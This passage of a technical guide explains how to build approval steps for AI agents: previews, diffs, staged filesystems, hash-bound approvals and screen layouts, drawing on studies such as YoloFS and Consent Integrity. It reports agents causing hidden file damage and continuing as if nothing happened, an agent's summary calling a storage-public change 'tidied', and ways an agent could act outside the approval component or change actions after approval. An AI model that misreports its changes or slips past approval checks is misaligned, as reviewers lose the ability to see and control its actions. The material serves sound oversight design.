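A database can try out a change inside a transaction, a group of statements that it keeps or discards as a whole. To preview a deletion, the software starts a transaction, runs the deletion, records what it removed, and rolls the transaction back, which restores the rows. PostgreSQL, a common database system, can also return the deleted rows, so the software can show some of them to the reviewer.

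A request to delete old test invoices might show "214 rows deleted" and five of the invoices. The count is exact, but the sample could mislead if the agent chose it. The sample should follow a fixed rule instead, such as showing the two oldest invoices, the two newest and the largest. If any of them names a real customer, the reviewer has a reason to refuse.

Even an exact count can omit some of the deleted rows. In a case Johnston explained on a PostgreSQL mailing list in 2011, a user deleted one row and the database automatically deleted five others that depended on it. The database reported "DELETE 1" because the count covers only the rows that the command deletes directly. A reviewer who relies on that count to approve deleting one customer might also be approving the deletion of all that customer's invoices. To catch this, the software can count the rows in every linked table before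 and after the deletion, while the transaction is still open.

A rollback doesn't undo changes to sequences, the counters that a database uses to number new rows, according to PostgreSQL's *Sequence Manipulation Functions*. If a preview adds ten invoices and then rolls back, the next real invoice skips ten numbers. This is usually harmless. But previewing a command that resets a counter would actually reset it, because the reset takes effect immediately and remains after the rollback.

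A builder can also run a change by accident while trying to preview it. PostgreSQL's EXPLAIN command shows how the database would carry out a statement, but with the ANALYZE option it also executes the statement. PostgreSQL's manual advises users to run it inside a transaction and roll back. The software should roll back as soon as it has the results, before the reviewer decides, because an open transaction may prevent other users from changing the same rows. For a busy database, running the preview on a recent copy is safer.

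### Messages, payments and permissions

An email or a payment has no earlier version to compare it with, but the software can still take the exact details from the tool call and look up related records.

| Action | Details to show | Records to compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Every recipient's address, the full text, the contents of each attachment | Company addresses, earlier correspondence |
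| Payment | Payee's account, amount, currency, whether it repeats | The invoice, earlier payments to that payee |
| Permission change | Who gains or loses access, and to what | Access before the change |

A display name isn't enough to identify who will receive a message, because two people can share a name and one address can deliver to a mailing list of hundreds. The software should expand the list and point out any address outside the company. For an attachment, it can open the file and report its size and column headings. In Hossain and colleagues' invoice example, "report.csv, 412 rows, columns: supplier, account number, amount" would show the reviewer that the file contains more than summary totals.

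For a payment, the most useful thing for the software to show may be a mismatch. If the invoice is for $480 and the agent proposes to pay $4,800, the software can find the difference by subtraction. It can also report that the company has never paid this account before, which often has an innocent explanation but is worth checking.

A change of permissions is easier to describe as a difference between two sets. Let A be the set of all combinations of a person, a resource and something the person may do with it. Then

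access gained = A(after) − A(before)

access lost = A(before) − A(after)

If an agent adds a group of 40 contractors to the readers of three folders that none of them could access before, the edit is a single line. But the first set has 120 entries, one for each contractor and folder. The screen can shorten them to "40 people gain read access to 3 folders" without losing anything, as long as the reviewer can expand the list of names.

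Roles, like groups, need expanding. A colleague at Anthropic asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude chose an administrator role. A diff showing only the role's name would have been accurate but not very informative. A list of the role's permissions would have included deleting things across the whole account.

Some systems let software check permissions directly. Kubernetes' *API concepts* mentions a permission check that software can send to the server as a request. This check covers the permissions currently in force, so to find what they will be after a change, the software has to work them out from the new role's definition, or apply the change to a test system and run the check there.

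### Shell commands on a staged filesystem

It can be hard to tell from the text of a shell command what it will do. "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in the file setup.py. Software can run the command on a copy of the filesystem instead of trying to predict its effects. It then compares the copy with the original and lists every file that the command created, changed, renamed or deleted.

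In April 2026, Zhong, Liao and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, Microsoft Research and Iowa State University proposed a filesystem that works this way. For their paper, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, they first collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 pointed out a weakness that hadn't necessarily hurt anyone.

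In the first two groups, 42% of the reports involved harm outside the project the agent was working on. The agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the reports that showed how it reacted. The loss was permanent in 40% of the reports that showed whether the user could recover.

The user's review, or lack of it, contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. The user had let the agent act without asking in 80 of them, and the approval prompt had shown a command without making its effects clear in 31. One prompt from OpenAI's Codex showed a multi-line script with error handling, although the script only replaced a word in one file. The prompt also included an option to stop asking about "sed -i", the part of the script that edits the file. Choosing it would have allowed similar edits to any file.

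These counts come from public complaints and security reports, so they don't measure how often each problem occurs in ordinary use. Someone who loses a home directory is much more likely to post about it than someone who loses a draft. Zhong and colleagues argue that excessive, uninformative prompts lead people to turn them off, which would make the 31 an underestimate. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the reports alone why people stopped reviewing.

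Their filesystem, YoloFS, copies a file only when a command writes to it, instead of copying the whole disk. It shows the agent a combined view of the original files and the agent's own changes. After each command, the agent receives a list of what changed and can return to an earlier state. At the end, the user reviews the net changes and decides whether to commit them to the real files or discard them. The agent cannot make that decision itself.

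Reading a password file can't be undone, so YoloFS pauses a command when it tries to open a sensitive file and asks the user about that path. The user's answer applies to the path whatever command the agent runs next, whereas a rule about "sed -i" leaves the agent free to change the same file with another program.

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. For instance, a command that was supposed to check code for errors deleted source files.

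| Agent | Result in the 11 tasks |
|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | Undid the damage in 8, left it for the user to review in 3 |
| Claude Code | Damage in 10, asked the user in 1 |
| GitHub Copilot | Damage in 10, asked the user in 1 |
| Gemini | Damage in 9, failed to run the command in 2 |
| Codex | Asked to run the command outside its restricted environment |

When Codex asked for approval, it named the command but not the damage it would do, so a user could easily have said yes. In the YoloFS runs, no changes reached the real files in any task.

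The three cases that Claude Code didn't correct resemble the billing change. In one, a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original. Claude mentioned the deletion but considered it a normal part of deployment. In another, an installation script replaced the project's settings with production defaults, which Claude considered expected. The file list was accurate both times, but the harmful change looked like a normal part of the task. A written rule that marks any deletion of a source folder as critical would have flagged the first case, however reasonable the deletion seemed.

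YoloFS also reduced the number of prompts. Across 112 routine file operations, Claude Code needed user input 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it. Its success rate was about the same (99% with YoloFS, 98% without). Codex needed user input 0.4 times per task without YoloFS.

In these tests, a script answered the prompts instead of a person, and it allowed the action wherever it could. The results therefore show that a list of effects helps an agent notice damage, but not that it helps a reviewer. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to spot. In a separate speed test that built the Linux kernel, YoloFS had more than 100,000 files to commit. Nobody will read a list that long, so the software has to pick out the critical changes by rule and group the rest.

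### Effects, intent and rules

YoloFS covers only files. If a command uploads a folder of invoices without changing anything on the disk, the list of file changes will be accurate but empty, and it won't show the upload. The builder can run the command on the copy with network access switched off and record every connection it attempts. Many commands won't finish without the network, and the builder should label those uninspectable, because allowing the connection would perform the real action during the preview. The same applies to database triggers that send emails and to any outside service without a dry run.

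A diff doesn't show whether the user wanted the change. The same line, switching storage from private to public, would be a serious mistake for a billing service but the right setting for a website's product photos. Showing the user's original instruction, word for word, next to the diff gives the reviewer something to judge it against. If the instruction was "Raise the timeout to 30" and the diff changes storage access, the mismatch is easy to see. An open-ended instruction, such as "get the billing service ready for launch", leaves much more to the reviewer's judgment.

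The rules for critical changes can miss settings that their author didn't think of. A rule about paths that end in "access" won't mark a setting called "visibility" that does the same thing. Rules that check one setting at a time can also miss combinations. Changing the log level from info to debug is normally routine, and so is sending logs to an outside monitoring company. Together, these changes could send customers' payment details to that company if the service writes those details to its debug log.

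As a safeguard, a team can treat every setting as critical unless someone has listed it as routine. New settings then get a person's attention by default, though reviewers will see more prompts until the list is reasonably complete. The team can also run its rules on the changes that led to past incidents and add a rule for each change the software would have let through unmarked.

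## Making sure the approved action is the one that runs

A diff that was accurate when the software computed it may be out of date by the time the action runs. The reviewer may take minutes or hours to answer, and in the meantime a colleague may edit the same file or the agent may revise its call. The screen may also have misrepresented the action, since researchers have shown that attackers can forge approval dialogs. Reviewers can't catch a change made after they click "Approve", so the software has to catch it.

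### Signed documents and payment codes

Digital signatures have the same problem. A signature covers the bytes of a file, but the signer reads whatever a program displays, and the two may not match. Specialists call the requirement that the displayed content match the signed file "what you see is what you sign". *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) applies this requirement to AI agents. Weng points out that hardware wallets, which hold the keys to cryptocurrency, meet it by sending transaction details straight from a secure chip to their own screen, so other software can't change them on the way.

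A signing device without such a screen offers less protection. A passkey, a login key often kept on a phone, signs what a web page sends it without showing it to the user (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, *Approve What, Exactly?*, 2026), so the user still has to trust the page.

For online payments that need full authentication, Article 5 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires the payment provider to show the payer the amount and the payee, and to tie the authentication code to both. Changing either one invalidates the code, and under Article 4 the provider may accept each code only once. A code for paying €480 to one supplier therefore can't authorise a payment of €4,800 or a payment to someone else.

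Agents need a stricter rule for groups of actions than the regulation sets for payments. The code for a batch of payments only has to be specific to the total and the payees, so swapping the amounts of two payments would change neither. An approval for an agent's batch should cover every payment separately. The regulation's rule on trusted payees is worth copying as it is. Providers may skip full authentication for payees on a trusted list, but not when the payer creates or changes the list. A builder can likewise treat any change to an agent's standing permissions as critical.

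The 2018 regulation, last amended in 2023, still applies, but the EU is replacing the law behind it. The agreed text of the new Payment Services Regulation, which the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in April, still requires a link to a specific amount and payee. Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, reports that the Council adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0. In early November the European Parliament had not yet held its second reading, so the new regulation wasn't law.

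### Consent Integrity

In June 2026, Weng proposed Consent Integrity, a property that an approval step has if it meets four conditions. Weng built a prototype that covers some of them.

| Condition | What it requires | Weng's prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful display | A trusted component computes the description from the real action, not from the agent's words | Built |
| Relevant facts | The description includes every fact that matters for security | Partly built |
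| Trusted channel | The agent can't write to the approval screen or answer the request itself | Assumed |
| Binding | No other action can run under the approval | Built |

The prototype also assumes full interception, meaning the agent can take consequential actions only through the trusted component. Without full interception, the other protections don't help much. If the billing agent can log in to the server directly, it can change the settings there without triggering a request, and no check inside the approval software will detect the change. A real system would need the operating system to confine the agent, which is probably harder to build than anything in the prototype.

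Weng's criteria are whether an action connects to the network, runs downloaded code, reads passwords or keys, deletes something irreversibly, gains higher privileges, or writes outside the agent's workspace. The billing agent's edit to storage access does none of these when it changes the settings file, so it would probably count as harmless under these criteria. A team therefore still needs its own rules for critical changes.

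No software can work out every relevant fact about every action. A compiled program, for instance, may give no readable indication of what it will do. Weng therefore sets a weaker, achievable goal. The software must show every relevant fact that its analysis can reliably extract, and if it can't classify something, it must label it uninspectable or high-risk. It may report that it can't explain an action, but it must never present a consequential action as safe when the analysis has failed. The other three conditions stay the same.

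The trusted channel may not need to be a separate device. Kodathala and colleagues compared approval on a phone with a trusted prompt on the agent's own computer, using scripted attacks and simulated reviewers. The results were the same in 137 of 140 combinations, and the other three differed because only the phone version let users approve similar actions in advance. But none of the attacks took over the computer's display, the situation where a phone would help most.

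### Binding an approval, step by step

Binding relies on a hash, a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from data. The same data always gives the same hash, and with a modern formula such as SHA-256 nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same one. The approval software should:

1. Write the proposed action in a standard form, with the tool's name and every input.
2. Add the version of the state it applies to, such as a hash of the current settings file.
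3. Add the user, the agent, the session, a unique request number and an expiry time.
4. Compute the hash of all this and store it with the action, where the agent can't change either.
5. Build the approval screen from the stored action, and record the reviewer's answer with the hash.
6. Just before execution, compute the hash again from the action about to run and the current state.
7. Refuse if the hashes differ, the approval has expired or the software has already used it. Otherwise, mark the approval as used and execute the action.

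In symbols, the software stores

h = H(action, state version, user, agent, session, request number, expiry)

and runs the action only if the value it computes at step 6 equals *h*.

The standard form keeps trivial differences from changing the hash. Kodathala and colleagues' design writes file paths in full, puts email addresses in lower case and splits shell commands into their separate parts. Kodathala and colleagues also found that a Microsoft design wrote decimal numbers in Python's style, so a checker written in another programming language would compute a different hash for three of five sample numbers. This error is safe, because the software refuses to run an action when the hashes differ, but it would block actions that the reviewer had approved.

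Their software also executes the stored action instead of asking the agent to submit it again. If the agent resubmits it with different inputs, nothing runs. Using an automated prover, they showed that the design runs each approved action at most once and runs only what the reviewer approved. The second guarantee depends on three assumptions: the reviewer decides from the trusted details instead of the agent's explanation, nobody else can register a device in the reviewer's name, and the page shows the request accurately. Without any one of these, the prover found a way for the guarantee to fail.

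Many developers can't assume that the software they already use binds each approval to the action that runs. Kodathala and colleagues tested the approval mechanisms in common toolkits for building agents and could measure binding in eight.

| Result | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Ran only the approved action | 3 |
| Did so unless someone altered the saved session | 1 |
| Allowed the action to change after approval | 4 |

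In five mechanisms, restoring an earlier saved state let an action run twice on a single approval, which could happen by accident when a system recovers from a crash. These results describe the toolkits' default behavior, and a careful team can close several of the gaps itself. The delay is too small to justify skipping this work, since the researchers' own software added about 3.5 milliseconds to a call that needed approval.

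### When a colleague edits the file

Suppose the reviewer refuses the billing agent's original request, and the agent then asks to make only the timeout change. The reviewer approves this at 10:00, but the change has to wait for a deployment at 10:30. At 10:15, a colleague edits the same settings file. Whether the agent's edit should still run depends on what the hash covers.

| What happens after approval | Hash covers only the action | Hash also covers the file version |
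|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Runs | Runs |
| The agent changes 30 seconds to 300 | Refused | Refused |
| A colleague raises retries from 3 to 10 | Runs | Refused |
| A colleague corrects a comment | Runs | Refused |

The change to retries matters even though the agent never touched that setting. With three retries and a 30-second timeout, a request that keeps failing occupies the service for up to 120 seconds, counting the first attempt. The reviewer agreed to that limit, but with ten retries it rises to 330 seconds. If the agent's action replaces the whole file instead of a single line, running it would also undo the colleague's change by setting retries back to three.

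Refusing to run an approved change because someone corrected a comment in the file can seem too strict. The builder could hash the parsed settings instead of the raw text, so that edits to comments and spacing don't cause a refusal. Hashing only the setting that the agent changes would cause even fewer refusals, but it would miss the problem with retries. That may be acceptable for an ordinary setting in a file that changes often, because every refusal leads to another prompt. For a critical change, the hash should cover the whole file, and the new request should show what has changed since the last approval.

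The final check and the write have to happen as one operation. If the software checks the file and writes to it two seconds later, a colleague can save an edit in between. Locking the file prevents this. Some systems offer the same protection for remote changes. Kubernetes, for example, refuses an update that carries an outdated version number.

The data to hash depends on the action. For an email, the hash should cover the contents of each attachment, since someone can replace report.csv without changing its name. It should also cover the expanded recipient list, in case a mailing list gains members. For a command such as "python3 setup.py", the hash should cover the contents of setup.py.

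### Saved plans, stale reviews and expiry

Terraform, the infrastructure tool, can save a plan to a file and then carry out exactly that plan. If another Terraform operation has changed the recorded state since, Terraform rejects the saved plan as stale. This is close to the binding procedure, but the check compares the plan with Terraform's record, so it can miss changes made outside Terraform, such as a colleague changing a server by hand. A team can reduce this risk by making a fresh plan shortly before execution and asking for approval again if it differs.

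GitHub, where programmers share and review code, has a similar optional safeguard that dismisses a pull request's approvals when someone adds new changes. Without it, an agent could get a harmless pull request approved, add another edit to fix a failing test, and merge both under the old approval. The shared code may also change while a pull request waits. GitHub can require the proposed code to include the latest shared version and pass its tests before anyone merges it, but passing the tests doesn't mean a person has reviewed the combined code.

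An approval can become outdated even when no file changes. Suppose a reviewer approves an email announcing Friday's launch, and the company postpones the launch on Thursday. The email, its recipients and its attachments haven't changed, so the hashes still match. Making approvals expire limits this risk. A few minutes is a sensible default for an action that can run immediately. For a scheduled action, the approval should last until the scheduled time, and the reviewer should be able to withdraw it. The approval should also end with the task, unlike folder access in Claude Cowork.

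Approving the parts of an action separately creates a related problem. *PerMIT* (2026) describes a system in which a sensitive tool accepts only values that the user typed or explicitly confirmed, character for character. According to the paper, an agent may still combine separately approved values without a joint review, and reusing a value may be inappropriate once the task has changed. A user might approve an auditor's address for one message and a file of raw invoices for another, without agreeing to send that file to the auditor.

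In Kodathala and colleagues' design, a user can approve several similar actions in advance. The recipients, accounts and files stay fixed, and only a payment amount, up to a limit, and free text of limited length can vary. The permission also has an expiry time and a maximum number of uses. Even so, one careless approval can do more damage than when each action is approved separately. In a simulated test of requests that changed the recipient, a reviewer who often approved without reading let through 70% of them with this option and 30% without it. A more attentive simulated reviewer let through none with it and 20% without it. The researchers chose how often each reviewer made mistakes, so the percentages don't predict what people would do.

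### When the same command does more than expected

Even when a command's text matches what was approved, its effects may not. In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) set up a project in Claude Code with permission for one exact command, which saves a set of changes in Git. The project also contained a hook, a script that Git runs automatically, which added every changed file to whatever the agent was saving. In 9 of 20 runs, the saved changes included edits to a notes file that the permission didn't mention. No attacker was involved, and in eight of those nine runs the agent ran the approved command unchanged.

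With only 20 runs, the true rate could be between about 26% and 66%. Wang also built the project to bring out the problem, so the result doesn't estimate how often this happens in ordinary work. Wang decided what the permission should cover instead of asking developers, some of whom would expect their own hook to run. Still, the experiment shows that checking whether a command exactly matches the approved one can miss a change in its effects.

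Wang then tested a form of binding that covers the user, agent, session, tool, inputs, scope and expiry. When Wang replayed the recorded runs, the binding stopped every case in which a helper agent had used a permission given to the main agent. But it stopped only one of the nine unwanted saves, the one where the agent had added a harmless second command, because every field matched in the other eight.

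A builder can avoid this by tying the approval to the result instead of the command. With a staged copy like the one in YoloFS, the software can put the exact files the reviewer approved into place without running the command again. The hook has already run by the time the reviewer sees the list, so the list includes the notes file. This works for files and some databases, but not for emails, payments or calls to outside services.

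### How often software can't tell

Weng tested the prototype on two public catalogues of commands written by other people. GTFOBins documents ways to misuse ordinary programs, and tldr-pages gives examples of normal use.

| Result | Documented abuses (1,330) | Ordinary commands (28,798) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for a specific danger | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| Marked uninspectable | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| Passed without a prompt | 10.0% | 4.1% |

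A single list of trusted programs causes both the 10.0% and the 87.0%. A command runs without a prompt if its program is on the list and the analysis finds nothing dangerous. If the program isn't on the list, the software usually marks the command uninspectable. All 133 abuses that passed without a prompt used trusted programs, and 83.4% of the ordinary commands were uninspectable only because their program wasn't on the list.

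Removing a program from the list therefore prevents it from being misused without approval, but also requires approval for every harmless use. If the list were empty, almost every command would need approval.

The prototype labeled a larger share of ordinary commands than of abuses "uninspectable", so the label alone gives a reviewer no reason to suspect abuse. Reviewers who saw it on most commands would soon learn to click past it. A specific warning is more informative, since it appeared about three times as often on abuses as on ordinary commands.

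The share of uninspectable commands may be well below 87.0% in everyday work. The catalogue covers 6,503 programs, many rarely used, and counts each example once, whereas a developer may run the same few programs hundreds of times a day. A team that trusts those few programs could remove many prompts. The 10.0% figure is also specific to its catalogue, which lists deliberate abuses rather than agents' accidental mistakes.

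Better analysis can help without changing the list. Weng reduced the silent passes from 15.0% to 10.0% by having the prototype recognise more writes outside the workspace, detect more attempts to read passwords and keys, and look inside nested commands. Weng doesn't report how many ordinary commands were uninspectable before these changes, so the number of extra prompts they caused is unknown.

The list can also be limited to particular uses of a program, such as displaying the status of a project, which leaves less room for abuse than trusting everything the program can do. For commands that remain uninspectable, the software can try a staged run before it asks a reviewer. If that fails too, the request should include what the software couldn't determine, such as "This script may contact outside servers", which is easier for a reviewer to act on than the word "uninspectable".

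## Laying out the approval screen

Even when the list of changes is accurate and the binding holds, the reviewer still has to read the request and work out its overall effect. In November 2026, Hossain and colleagues measured how much the screen affects this task by showing people the same kinds of request through four different interfaces.

### Four ways to show a request

Eighty unpaid volunteers recruited through social media used the interfaces, 20 people to each. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, for a total of 960. The requests involved email, shared documents and purchasing, and came up during tasks of up to 12 steps. Half of the requests broke a rule that the user had set.

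The short description was a conventional prompt. The exact-arguments interface added the inputs of the tool call, such as the file and the recipient. The full-log interface added the user's original restriction and a record of everything the agent had done, in time order. The consequence view contained the same facts as the full log, organised around what the pending action would do. In the invoice case, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would pass them to the auditor. The reviewer still had to judge whether that broke the user's restriction.

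| Interface | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Comprehension | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Consequence view | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The evidence that organising it helps is weaker. After adjustment for the type and length of task, the unsafe approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower with the consequence view than with the full log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so it includes no effect. Hossain and colleagues also didn't register their analysis in advance, and describe it as exploratory. The clearest advantage over the log was that people decided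 about five seconds faster, though the interval for that difference only just excludes zero.

The full-log interface added the user's restriction and the log together, so the experiment can't show which accounts for the fall from 43.3% to 32.5%. This matters to a builder because a restriction takes a few seconds to read and a log takes much longer. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) describes a planned experiment that should help, in which developers will review an agent's code with the diff alone, or with the diff plus the original prompt, a short rationale or the full session record.

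The consequence view led people to refuse 37 more of the 120 bad requests than the short description did, but also 7 more of the 120 good ones. That is an excellent trade-off when half of the requests are bad. If only 10 in 1,000 are bad, the same rates would stop about three more bad requests and refuse about 58 more good ones. At the median times, reviewing all 1,000 would also take nearly five hours longer. People probably behave differently when bad requests are rare, but this estimate is a good reason to reserve the full layout for critical changes and actions that can't be inspected.

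### What goes where

Hossain and colleagues built the consequence view on four principles: restate what the user asked for, show the exact action, combine its consequences into one statement, and make every claim checkable. For an action that changes settings, files or permissions, these principles suggest the following order:

1. The user's instruction, word for word, with any restrictions.
2. Every critical change from the deterministic diff, with its old and new values.
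3. The combined consequence, with links to the evidence for it.
4. The remaining changes, grouped and counted.
5. Anything the software couldn't determine.
6. The model's summary, with a label saying that the model wrote it.

The screen has to show the instruction in the user's own words, because an agent that misunderstood the task will also paraphrase it wrongly. The instruction also needs to be separate from the agent's permissions, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends, based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners. The billing agent is allowed to edit the settings file, so "Permission: granted" would be true, but the reviewer couldn't tell from it whether anyone wanted public storage. The practitioners also cared whether they could undo an action, so that information deserves its own line.

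Putting the model's summary last should keep it from satisfying reviewers too early, but this is an inference, because Hossain and colleagues didn't test the summary's position. Leaving it out would also be defensible, since the consequence view used nothing from the agent's account. But the summary can be informative once the reviewer has seen the changes. A reviewer who already knows that storage would become public learns from the word "tidied" that the agent treated the change as housekeeping, and may want to check its other work.

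Here is the billing request as a conventional prompt might show it:

```
The billing agent wants to edit a file

  Raised the timeout and tidied the settings file.

  settings.yaml                              View file

  [Approve]   [Refuse]
```

Suppose the storage holds 2,318 files, and the names of 1,904 of them begin with "invoice". The same request could look like this:

```
YOUR INSTRUCTION
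  "Raise the billing timeout to 30 seconds."

CRITICAL CHANGES: 1 of 3
  storage.access       private -> public               [A]

WHAT THIS WOULD DO
  Anyone with a file's address could open the 2,318
  files in billing-files. The names of 1,904 of them
  begin with "invoice".                                [B]
  Can you undo it? You can make the files private
  again, but you can't recall copies people have made.

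OTHER CHANGES: 2 of 3
  timeout_seconds      10 -> 30                        [A]
  log_level            debug -> info                   [A]

NOT CHECKED
  Account-wide rules that might block public access
  (the software has no permission to read them)
  Tests: no run found for this version

WRITTEN BY THE AGENT, NOT VERIFIED
  "Raised the timeout and tidied the settings file."

[A] Settings comparison       [B] File list, 10:02

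  [Approve]   [Refuse]
```

The second screen is much longer, but a reviewer who reads only its first few lines sees an instruction about a timeout and a change to storage access. In the conventional prompt, the reviewer has to click a link to see that mismatch. The counts also let the reviewer check that no changes are missing, since the one critical change and two others add up to the total of three.

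The section on what the software didn't check should appear even when it is empty, with a line such as "All checks completed".

### Separating conclusions from evidence

An approval screen that mixes conclusions with evidence makes it hard to tell which sentences anyone has checked. For example, "No customer data is affected" is a conclusion, which the reviewer can check against the evidence by opening a list of the files in the storage.

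The remedy is to decide in advance, field by field, what code fills in and what the model may write. Microsoft's engineers sorted the fields of their shift-log summaries this way in a matter of hours, using a spreadsheet, and turned the answers into a registry that the software enforces. A registry for approval requests might start like this:

| Field | Who fills it | How the software checks it |
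|---|---|---|
| User's instruction | Code | Compares it with the stored message |
| Old and new values | Code | Computes the diff again |
| Consequence | Code, from a sentence template | Takes every name and number from a record |
| Whether the change is reversible | Code, from a list the team wrote | Uses "unknown" if the change isn't on the list |
| Test result | Code | Finds the run and compares the version tested |
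| Reason for the edit | Model | Can't check it, so adds a label |

A sentence template is a fixed sentence with blanks. Whenever a request would make storage public, the software fills in "Anyone with a file's address could open the [number] files in [name]". A model can help draft the template, but a person checks the wording once, and the software reuses it for every later request. If no template fits a critical change, the screen should show the old and new values and list the effect as unknown.

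Letting a model choose the plain-language description for each request is riskier. Yan built a system in which a model reads the technical descriptions of an agent's tools and labels what each tool can do, such as spend money or delete things. On 100 tools that Yan hadn't used to refine the instructions, the model's main label agreed with human annotators 90% of the time, but its full set of labels matched theirs for only 69% of the tools. Yan deliberately included ambiguous tools, so ordinary ones may be easier to label. If a tool archives a message and also deletes the original, a missing label can hide the deletion from the reviewer. Designers can safely use a model's labels to add warnings to the screen, but they shouldn't use them to remove any.

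The model will sometimes make factual claims anyway. The software can require it to attach the identifier of a record to each one, then check three things:

1. The record exists.
2. It concerns this action and this version of the files.
3. It supports the claim.

Suppose the agent writes "All tests pass" and cites test run 17. Ordinary code can find run 17, confirm that no test failed, and compare the hash of the version tested with the hash of the version awaiting approval. If the agent edited the file after the run, the hashes differ and the claim fails the check. Some claims can't be fully checked this way. If the agent writes that a change "follows team conventions" and cites a style guide, code can confirm that the guide exists but can't determine whether the change complies with it.

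A second model could judge such claims, but the one Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried accepted almost twice as many as a person did. Microsoft also uses a model to link the conclusions in its summaries to source records, and calls this the newest and least validated part of its system. A bad link may do more harm than no link, because reviewers can take it as proof without opening it. The screen should therefore show a link as evidence only when code has completed all three checks, and mark the other claims "not verified".

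### When the consequence statement is wrong

The consequence statement is also a summary, so a reviewer may believe it for the same bad reasons. Hossain and colleagues raise this objection to their own design, calling the statement a new point of trust. The worry is realistic, since Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' display raised people's confidence in wrong answers.

The volunteers saw only correct statements, so 24.2% is a best case. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues ran the software that produces the statements on 120 actions that broke a user's rule. It identified 107, missed 7, and reported that it had too little evidence to judge the other 6. It did worse on violations that depended on earlier steps, identifying 69 of 80. When the researchers removed part of the record of the agent's actions, that fell to 51 of 80.

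A rough calculation shows how accurate the statements need to be. Suppose that when a statement omits the problem, reviewers approve the bad request as readily as they approved harmless ones, which was 85.8% of the time. If the statements omit the problem in a share *m* of bad requests, the unsafe approval rate is

24.2% × (1 − m) + 85.8% × m

This reaches 32.5%, the rate for the full log, when *m* is about 13.5%. So the consequence view would lose its whole advantage over the log if roughly one statement in seven left out the problem. The seven outright misses come to 5.8%, which is below that limit, but not by a comfortable margin. If the record were incomplete, the software could easily exceed the limit, although the gaps would also make the log less useful.

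Several features of the layout limit the damage a wrong statement can do. The critical changes appear above the statement, so a reviewer can compare the two. The statement describes an effect without judging it, so the reviewer can't simply agree that the action is "safe". When the software lacks evidence, it lists a gap instead of guessing. The layout has not passed the test that Hossain and colleagues recommend, which is to show people deliberately wrong statements and count how many they catch.

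The statement can also be correct but too compressed. When violations ran through several intermediate steps, the volunteers approved 7 of 30 bad requests with the consequence view, the same number as with the log. In those cases the screen could show the chain, for example "invoices.csv → combined.csv → report.csv → auditor", with a link for each arrow. Hossain and colleagues suggest something similar but haven't tested it.

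### Long lists of changes

Three settings fit on one screen, but an agent's pull request may change dozens of files. Research on code review gives some idea of what reviewers miss in changes that large.

A file's position in a review can affect whether reviewers notice a mistake in it, at least for some mistakes. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to five files. They put one defect in the first file and a different one in the last, and swapped the two files for about half of the participants. When the file with an unhandled special case came first, 61% found the defect, compared with 36% when it came last. For the other defect, a missing command that let the program run on into the wrong branch, the difference was smaller (52% and 43%) and could easily be chance.

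Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Around three-quarters of them thought a file's position had not affected whether they found the defects, so reviewers are unlikely to correct for it themselves.

Project histories show a much weaker pattern. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 pull requests that changed more than one file. It counted a file as having a missed bug if the next pull request to touch that file fixed a bug in it. That share rose from 56.7% of files in first position to 61.5% of those in thirtieth. The measure is crude, since the later fix may have had nothing to do with the earlier change. Files also appear in alphabetical order, so early and late files may contain different kinds of code.

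The size of the change had a clearer effect on attention. Each additional file lowered the odds that a reviewer would comment on a given file by about 8.7%, so a file in a ten-file change had roughly half the odds of getting a comment as a file in a two-file change. But comments are not a reliable sign of safety, because reviewers had commented slightly more often on the files that later needed a fix.

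Smaller changes weren't consistently safer either. Missed bugs were common in changes to two or three files (over 60%) and to more than 20 (over 59%), but much less common in changes to ten (35.1%). Rahman and colleagues suggest that a very small change may give reviewers too little context. The drop at ten files is so large that it could also come from something peculiar to the data, and they rightly don't tell teams to aim for that number.

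In one experiment, splitting a code change into separate requests reduced false alarms but didn't help reviewers find more defects. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019) gave 14 people a single pull request that combined a new feature with a reorganisation of existing code, and gave another 14 the same work as two pull requests. The groups took about the same time and found similar numbers of defects, 20 with the combined version and 17 with the split one, though with so few participants the study could have missed a moderate effect. The people with the combined version reported six problems that weren't real, while the other group reported one. In an approval step, fewer false alarms would mean fewer refusals of good requests. The researchers also cite an experiment by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli in which people reviewed small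 changes significantly better than long, complex ones.

Research on AI-written code suggests that a warning is more useful right beside the change it concerns. Dissanayake and colleagues included some tasks where the agent's code visibly failed its tests. Participants caught a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the very next task, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, but any vigilance the failure produced seems to have faded within one task. The effect of a general warning at the top of a long screen may fade just as quickly.

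#### Rules for ordering, collapsing and splitting

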